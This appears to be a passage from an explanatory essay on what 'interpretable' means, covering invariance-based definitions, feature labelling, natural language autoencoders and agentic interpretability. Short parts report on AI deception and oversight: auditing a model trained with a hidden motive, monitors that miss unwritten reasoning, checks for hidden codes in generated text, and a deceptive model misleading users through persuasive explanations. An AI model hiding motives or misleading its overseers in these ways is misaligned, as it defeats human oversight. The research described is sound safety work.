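One problem is that a model can have too many possible inputs to check. The currency model has only four, so anyone can check them all. But a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

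Information invariance requires that the input have a much smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the prediction. If five yes-or-no facts determine the output, there are only 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations to check.

This simplifies only half of the job. Someone still has to check that the system extracts the five facts correctly from each image, and there are as many images as before. A classifier's summary might have an entry called "wolf-like face" that actually responds to snow, and all 32 combinations could still look right.

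*The Standard Interpretable Model* describes an experiment in which such mistakes happened. Three models that process both images and text had to rank copies of a handwritten digit, coloured in different shades of red, by how red they were. The models often got the order wrong and mostly disagreed with each other. Two of them sometimes changed their answer when two images swapped places. In one of these two, the internal representations of the images contained enough information to recover the correct order perfectly, so its mistakes probably arose when it turned that information into an answer.

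If any translation were allowed, translating both "repays" and "defaults" as "the bank has decided" would make the two routes agree for every model. Barbiero and colleagues rule this out with concept-closure invariance, which requires a translation to preserve the meaning of each concept. They treat a concept as a set of words together with the set of things those words describe. A translation is sound if the old and new words describe the same things. For example, "noir" is a sound French translation of "black", but "un" ("one") is not.

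The currency model shows why this condition is needed. Suppose the translation accidentally swaps the two features, so that "loan in euros" becomes "income in euros" and vice versa. The two routes still agree in all four rows, because the model only checks whether the currencies differ. But if an applicant earns dollars and wants to borrow in euros, the loan officer will read that the applicant earns euros and wants to borrow in dollars. The officer will still predict the model's output correctly, but may give the applicant the useless advice to borrow in euros, which the applicant already wants to do.

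Concept closure rules out the swap, because "loan in euros" and "income in euros" describe different sets of applicants. But the bank can't discover the mistake from predictions alone and has to compare the words with real applications. Barbiero and colleagues had described a similar swap in 2025, between the Latin words for zero and one, and noted that choosing the right translation in such cases takes additional information.

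A user may still predict a model's outputs without understanding how it behaves. To address this, Barbiero and colleagues require structural invariance, which means that the model must come from a class the user can reason about. If the user can reason only about weighted sums, the model must be a weighted sum. In medical risk scoring, where an increase in a risk factor should never lower the score, they would exclude an unrestricted neural network regardless of its accuracy.

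Structural invariance overlaps with inference equivariance. In the 2026 version, the user's matching prediction rule must belong to the set of mental models that the user can reason with, so the student already fails inference equivariance. The two conditions give different results if a neural network happens to learn the currency rule exactly. The researcher could predict this network perfectly, but Barbiero and colleagues would exclude it because it comes from a class with no well-defined structure. Excluding it is like calling one of two identical rule lists opaque because of the search that produced it. Structural invariance makes more sense as a guarantee. If the bank promises to use only weighted sums, users know something about how the model will treat untested applications and how it will behave after retraining.

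### How the definition changed

The three papers also represent the user differently.

| | August 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The two routes agree | The two routes agree, plus three more conditions | Shared meanings, predictions that depend only on shared concepts, and combinations the user can follow |
| The user | One fixed function | A set of possible mental models | A vocabulary, a way of applying it, and limited capacity to reason |
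| Predicting the output | The whole definition | Necessary but not sufficient | One of several things a user may want to do |

Under the 2025 definition, every function is interpretable in principle, because one can always imagine a user and a translation that make the routes agree. The definition is therefore informative only once someone specifies the user. In the June 2026 version, the requirements themselves can vary. *The Standard Interpretable Model* gives a procedure for turning any set of premises about a user into mathematical conditions, and applies it to users with a fixed vocabulary and limited time or computing power.

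The first of its three conditions is that the model must preserve the user's ordering. If a user judges that one applicant has a heavier debt burden than another, the model's score for debt burden must also be higher for that applicant. The size of the difference doesn't matter. Suppose the user rates three applicants 5.0, 5.1 and 9.0. A model that scores them 10, 20 and 30 meets the condition, but one that scores them 5.1, 5.0 and 9.0 doesn't, even though its scores are much closer to the user's. In a test on artificial data, an ordinary neural network had the smallest average error in matching people's scores but changed their order most often.

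The second condition is that a change to the input that leaves every shared concept as it was must also leave the prediction as it was. With one concept and one output, the size of a violation is

1 − cos² *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the direction in which the output rises fastest and the direction in which the concept rises fastest. Suppose a bank's risk score rises by 3 for each unit of debt and by 4 for each kilometre between the applicant's home and the nearest branch, and only debt is a shared concept. Then cos *θ* is 3/√(3² + 4²) = 0.6, and the violation is 0.64. It would be 0 if distance had no effect.

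A weakness of the measure is that nonzero violations can depend on the units of the inputs, although a violation of zero means the same thing in any units. If the bank records debt in units a hundred times larger, the score rises by 300 per unit and the violation falls to about 0.0002, even though every applicant gets the same score as before. This makes some of the paper's results hard to interpret. For example, the paper reports violations above 0.8 when the language model Qwen2.5 writes out its reasoning, and concludes that the model's predictions are largely independent of that reasoning.

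The last condition limits how the model may combine concepts. Each type of function that a user can follow has an identifying property. For a straight line, the value at any point equals the average of the values at equal distances on either side. At *c* = 3, the line 2*c* equals 6, the average of its values at 2 and 4. The curve *c*² fails this test because it equals 9 at *c* = 3, while its values at 2 and 4 average 10. A program can run this test without a human reader.

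A model can do well on the second condition and still be too complex for a person to understand. Steerling-8B is a language model designed around concepts, about 33,000 of which have labels supplied by its developers. Its predictions depended almost entirely on around 500 of the labelled concepts, but *The Standard Interpretable Model* acknowledges that even 500 are difficult for a person to inspect or combine.

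### Does the definition reward data fit?

Rüping's trivial model, "everyone repays", passes the 2025 test for anyone who knows what it is, since both routes always lead to "repays". The January 2026 paper by Barbiero and colleagues excludes it because its output depends on fewer than two parts of the input, not because it is inaccurate. The currency model is acceptable by that standard, and would be even if borrowers with mismatched currencies turned out to be the most reliable.

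Information invariance comes closest to rewarding accuracy, because the summary has to keep the information relevant to the task. If the task is to predict what borrowers actually do, the summary must keep every fact that helps. But the model can contain those facts and its predictions can still be wrong. A model that predicts "repays" whenever a good model predicts "defaults", and vice versa, contains exactly as much information but is wrong whenever the good model is right.

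*The Standard Interpretable Model* makes the separation explicit. Training looks for the model *f* that solves

minimise error(*f*), provided that *f* is interpretable for the user *h*.

This has the same form as Rüping's first problem. The algorithm optimises data fit, and interpretability restricts which models it may consider. Barbiero and his co-authors therefore treat data fit as separate from interpretability, whereas Sondhauss and Weihs counted it as half of interpretability.

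The same paper claims that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". It proposes adding a second component, called a residual, to an interpretable model. The residual can use any information in the input to correct the interpretable part's predictions, but the training method prevents it from influencing what the interpretable part learns. Anyone can switch the residual off and recover the interpretable model.

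The experiments tested this on small language models trained on simple stories. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A model that used only 623 concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model. Adding a residual closed most of this gap. Changing a concept had the same average effect on the predictions whether the residual was on or off, so people can still use the concepts to influence the full model.

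However, the full model doesn't meet the second condition as stated, because its predictions also depend on things outside the shared concepts. With the residual off, the model meets the condition, but its perplexity returns to roughly that of the model with concepts alone. The experiment produced an accurate model with an interpretable one inside it, and the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability remains. Rüping's local models played a similar role to the residual, but his users could see which cases those models handled and limit their number, whereas the residual can affect every word.

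### Where the user comes from

Barbiero and colleagues' 2026 symmetries paper describes a user by properties of the models they can reason about, such as linearity. These properties "are assumed to be given". If the bank assumes that its loan officers can reason about any tree with up to ten leaves, it can prove that its three-leaf tree is one of them, but it can't prove the assumption, which is a claim about people. The student and the researcher in the example differ only because Barbiero and colleagues stipulated what each could do.

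The user's repertoire also contains everything the user could think, which may be much more than they know. Inference equivariance holds if some mental model in the repertoire matches the machine, even if the user has never formed it. Suppose the researcher has seen the currency model's answers in only the first three rows of the table. "Default if the currencies differ" fits these answers, but so does "default if anything is in euros". Both rules are in the researcher's repertoire, and they give different answers for the fourth row. So the model counts as interpretable for this researcher, even though they can't yet predict its answer for that row.

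People may be unable to use a model even when they can see it. The eight-feature apartment model was a weighted sum, which many adults can follow in principle, but the people who saw all its weights were the worst at predicting its output. If we respond by removing eight-term sums from these people's repertoire, then the repertoire comes from an experiment and the definition only records the result.

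Marconato and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that the transformations a person can simulate depend on that person's knowledge and cognitive limits, so they can't be specified in advance, but user studies can assess them. They also said that alignment doesn't guarantee successful communication, since people may be inattentive, confused or overloaded with information. Alignment doesn't have to be perfect, either. To explain whether an apple is ripe, a machine and a person need to agree about "red" but perhaps not about "blue".

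*The Standard Interpretable Model* divides the work in a similar way. Once someone has chosen the premises, checking whether a model satisfies them takes mathematics, not a user study. The choice of premises depends on the users and calls for studies of people, as does any claim that a person can predict what a model will do. The bank can use this division to decide which parts of its claim to prove and which to test. A proof alone can't show that its loan officers understand the model.

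Murphy argued in 2023 that interpretability varies too much between users and tasks to have a universal mathematical definition. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four conditions refer to a particular user, so the definition can be universal and still allow for differences between people. This is a fair reply, but the definition is universal only in a limited sense, because applying it still requires information about each user.

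Another objection is that the mathematics will be unfamiliar to many researchers. Barbiero and colleagues accept that rigour and accessibility are in tension, but say readers can understand each condition through examples.

They also consider whether their conditions leave out something essential, and reply that researchers can add or refine conditions as they discover new properties. *The Standard Interpretable Model* still lists this as an open problem. The list of conditions had already changed between January and June 2026, losing inference equivariance, which had been the entire definition in 2025.

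## What "interpretable" means for large neural networks

A loan officer can look at the bank's whole decision tree, even if she can't follow it, but nobody can read a large language model this way. A person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need almost 32 years to multiply by each of a billion weights once, and large models have many billions. People instead read a description of the network or part of it, such as a label, a diagram or a paragraph of text.

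Feng and Michie distinguished data fit from mental fit, assuming that the reader sees the rule that makes the predictions. If the reader sees a description of the model instead, there is a third fit to check. For each case, let *y* be the true answer, *m* the model's prediction, *d* the prediction that the description implies, and *u* the prediction of a person who has read the description.

| Fit | Comparison | Question |
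|---|---|---|
| Data fit | *m* with *y* | Is the model right about the world? |
| Faithfulness | *d* with *m* | Is the description right about the model? |
| Mental fit | *u* with *d* | Can the reader use the description? |

The bank's tree was itself the model, so there was no need to check whether it described the model faithfully. The comparison for mental fit covers only the "evaluable in the head" half of Feng and Michie's definition. It doesn't test understanding, since a clerk can apply a description without knowing what its terms mean.

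Suppose the bank replaces the tree with a large network that reads the whole application file. The bank tells its loan officers that the network predicts "defaults" for anyone who missed a payment and has high debts. On 1,000 past loans, the network is right 800 times and the rule in this description 850 times, but the two agree only 700 times. An officer who checked the description against the repayment records would judge it accurate, yet it is wrong about the network's prediction in 300 cases. The description is readable, because the officers understand it, but unfaithful to the network. A printout of all the network's weights, with instructions for multiplying them, would be faithful because it determines the network's output for every applicant, but no officer could read it well enough to work out even one output.

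A description can also match the model's predictions but be wrong about which inputs the model uses. Suppose the network relies on postcodes, and people in some postcodes miss more payments. A description that mentions only missed payments might still match the network's predictions for 95 percent of applicants. The bank could check for this error by changing only the postcode on an application and seeing whether the prediction changes.

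### Labels for internal features

Much current research describes a network one piece at a time. For each input, the units in a layer produce a list of numbers, called activations. A single unit usually has no simple meaning, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features from a much longer list, with only a few active at once. One feature might be active on text about overdrafts. An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to label by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a program in which language models write and score the labels.

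*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a simple version of this procedure. Each feature compares two responses, and is positive when the first shows more of some quality and negative when the second does. The researchers give GPT-5.1 the five pairs with the strongest activations, and it proposes a label for what distinguishes the responses. They then give GPT-5 mini the label and 100 other pairs with strong activations. For each pair, it picks the response that fits the label better, or neither.

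If the label is good, these choices should match the feature's activations. To test whether the match could be due to chance, the researchers use a permutation test. They shuffle the activations among the pairs many times and count how often the match is at least as close as the original. They call a feature interpretable if the *p*-value is below 0.05 after correcting for the number of features tested.

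This standard is easy to meet. Suppose the researchers test 100 features, so each needs a *p*-value below 0.0005. Leaving "neither" aside, a label that identifies the right response in 70 of 100 pairs would pass, because guessing does that well only about once in 25,000 attempts. The label would still be wrong about the other 30 pairs, all of which have strong activations.

Other scores give a better idea of how a label fails. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), GPT-4o mini takes a detection test, in which it sees a label and has to say which texts match it. Some of the texts activated the feature and others are random. For another score, called clarity, it writes new texts from the label, and the researchers measure how strongly these activate the feature. If *P* is the probability that such a text activates the feature more than a random one does, then, leaving ties aside,

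clarity = 2*P* − 1.

If the new texts win 90 percent of these comparisons, clarity is 0.8. Clarity penalises labels that are too broad, while detection penalises labels that are too narrow. For the overdraft feature, the label "money" would have low clarity, because most texts about money don't activate the feature. The label "overdraft fees at student banks" would do badly on detection, because it misses most of the texts that activate the feature.

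Both scores concern what activates a feature, which can differ from what the feature does. The overdraft feature might make the bank's network more likely to write "defaults", and a reader couldn't learn this from the label "overdrafts" alone. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a test for such effects, in which researchers strengthen, reverse or remove the feature's activation while the network writes, and a language model judges whether the labeled concept becomes more or less common in the output. Researchers call the resulting score "faithfulness", although a label that correctly predicts activations is also faithful to part of what the model does.

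A feature's label can be faithful and readable and still not tell people what they want to know. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examines language models that grade summaries. It selects features from these models and takes their labels, all written by one small language model, from the public website Neuronpedia. Of the labelled features, 36 percent had labels with no evident connection to evaluating text, and only a few had labels directly related to grading summaries, such as "errors and mistakes". The largest identifiable group of labels was about numbers, which makes sense because the activations were recorded just before the model gave its score. Such labels may be accurate, but they don't help a reader who wants to know why a summary got a low grade.

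### Can a language model stand in for a human reader?

The scorer in these tests is usually another language model. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an "interpretability score" that averages GPT-4o's ratings of 100 features, though it also compares GPT-4o's judgements with those of human annotators.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gives some of the best evidence for using a language model as the reader. People saw several texts that activated a feature and one that didn't, and had to find the odd one out without a label for the feature. Across 56 features they were right 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent when the texts came from the feature's strongest activations. A language model's scores on the same test ranked the features much as the human scores did, with a correlation of 0.85, though people mostly did better.

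The language model here resembles a heuristic measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such measures were most appropriate once a test with human subjects had been done. The human test supports using a language model to rank features by how easily people can spot their pattern. The test included no labels, so it doesn't show that people understand them.

Machine readers also lack many of the limits that make mental fit hard to achieve. A language model can interpret credit jargon and keep hundreds of definitions in context, so it might score "high revolving utilisation in a thin file" as highly as a version in everyday words. A high score may not mean that an explanation helps people. In Ai and colleagues' 2025 trial, language models preferred explanations that taught people no more than the experts' explanations did. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which develops predictive models for language models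 to read, acknowledges that it is unclear how well its tests measure interpretability for humans.

Researchers can still test people directly on a small scale. *Semantic Regexes* includes a user study of 12 features from GPT-2, an early language model, in which people had to use a feature's label to write phrases that would or would not activate it. A person can succeed only if the label is faithful and they understand it.

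### Turning activations into sentences

A label describes one feature from a fixed list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a whole list of activations in a few short paragraphs instead. They start with copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns the activations into text. Another, the reconstructor, gets only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. If *h* is the original list, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average list over many inputs, their score is

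1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

The score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it rebuilds every list perfectly. Training adjusts both copies to raise the score, which typically began at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. The reader in this definition is a machine, the reconstructor. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model might be processing at the end of each. They then trained both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these descriptions. In early experiments without this step, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while the score went up. The reconstructor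 could use this text but people could not, so a good fit to a machine reader doesn't guarantee mental fit.

The text stayed readable with the extra step, though the writing got steadily worse during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the wording contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

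Readable descriptions with high scores can still contain false claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. The verbalizers often made such mistakes, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstruction score rose. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for identifying false claims. Claims were more reliable when they described a passage's general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

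Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims by reading the passage. They couldn't check claims about the model's internal state that way, so they used interventions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, ending the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's real activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the model's output, although the method often failed to control it.

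In another case, an early version of the same model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples are stronger evidence than a good reconstruction score because they came from outside the method.

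Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help auditors find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors with the descriptions, but without access to the training data, succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without them. But the auditors were AI agents, so the test didn't measure how much a human auditor would learn.

### Defining interpretability by mechanism

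Some researchers aim to find the mechanism that produces a network's behaviour, and their success doesn't depend on whether a reader understands it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". This would mean breaking a network into components and describing how they interact to produce its behaviour. By this standard, a description that leaves out part of the mechanism is incomplete, even if it satisfies every reader.

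This puts faithfulness first but still depends partly on the reader, because Lindsey says the components should be "interpretable". A network might break down into a million components that are each easy to understand, but nobody could take in the whole account, just as nobody could add up the 2,000 plainly named items in the bank's score. The account might still be valuable, because a program could search it for signs of deception.

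In the December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that fully accounting for a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitoring its deployed models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only written reasoning may miss problems. Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

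These changes are decisions about which research will be useful soon, and don't refute the definition by mechanism. Text descriptions also have drawbacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer may infer things that the activations don't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a particular sentence. A sparse autoencoder does a much simpler calculation, so it is less likely to add information that isn't there. A verbalizer's descriptions also cover what a network represents at one point, and can't explain the algorithm it carries out across its layers.

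### Asking the model to teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model help people understand it through conversation, which can adapt to the user in a way that a description written in advance can't. The paper calls this "agentic interpretability" and contrasts it with "inspective" methods, which look inside the model. The model has to offer help without waiting for the right question, continue over several turns, and work out what the user knows, so that the user comes to understand the model better.

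A loan officer, for instance, might ask the bank's network why it refuses so many self-employed applicants. The network could infer from the conversation that the officer understands missed payments but not the term "thin file", explain it, and then set a few practice cases. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that teaches chess players this way, adding conversation to the puzzles that Schut and colleagues gave to grandmasters.

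One objection is that a persuasive account may be false. The skill a good teacher uses to adapt to a student would also help a deceptive model mislead its user. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit deceptive models, and that inspective methods may be better where the stakes are high. They also acknowledge that models don't know why they behave as they do, so even a cooperative model may give a wrong explanation.

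In some studies, models explain their own activations better than other models can, which seems to show that they have special access to their own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage comes from how the models are built. A model's activations are already in the form it processes, while another model needs them translated. The advantage is therefore not evidence that a model can introspect in the way people are thought to.

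Kim and colleagues suggest checking what users have learned with a test much like forward simulation. After the conversation, the loan officer might predict the network's output for 50 new applications. These predictions are scored against the network's actual outputs, so a convincing but false explanation should lead to a low score, as long as the test includes cases where the explanation leads to wrong predictions.

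This test compares *u* directly with *m* and leaves out *d*, the prediction that the explanation implies. A low score could mean that the explanation was unfaithful or that the officer misunderstood it. Because there are only two possible predictions, an officer who misapplies an unfaithful explanation may still get the right answer. The bank could distinguish unfaithful explanations from misunderstandings by having the officer write down the explanation, then asking other people to apply it to the same applications.

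Kim and colleagues also suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers change a model's internal activity while the model explains what is happening. If the explanation conflicts with the known effects of the change, the researchers have a reason to doubt the explanation. This would combine conversation with the inspective methods, but Kim and colleagues offer it as a direction for research and report no experiment.
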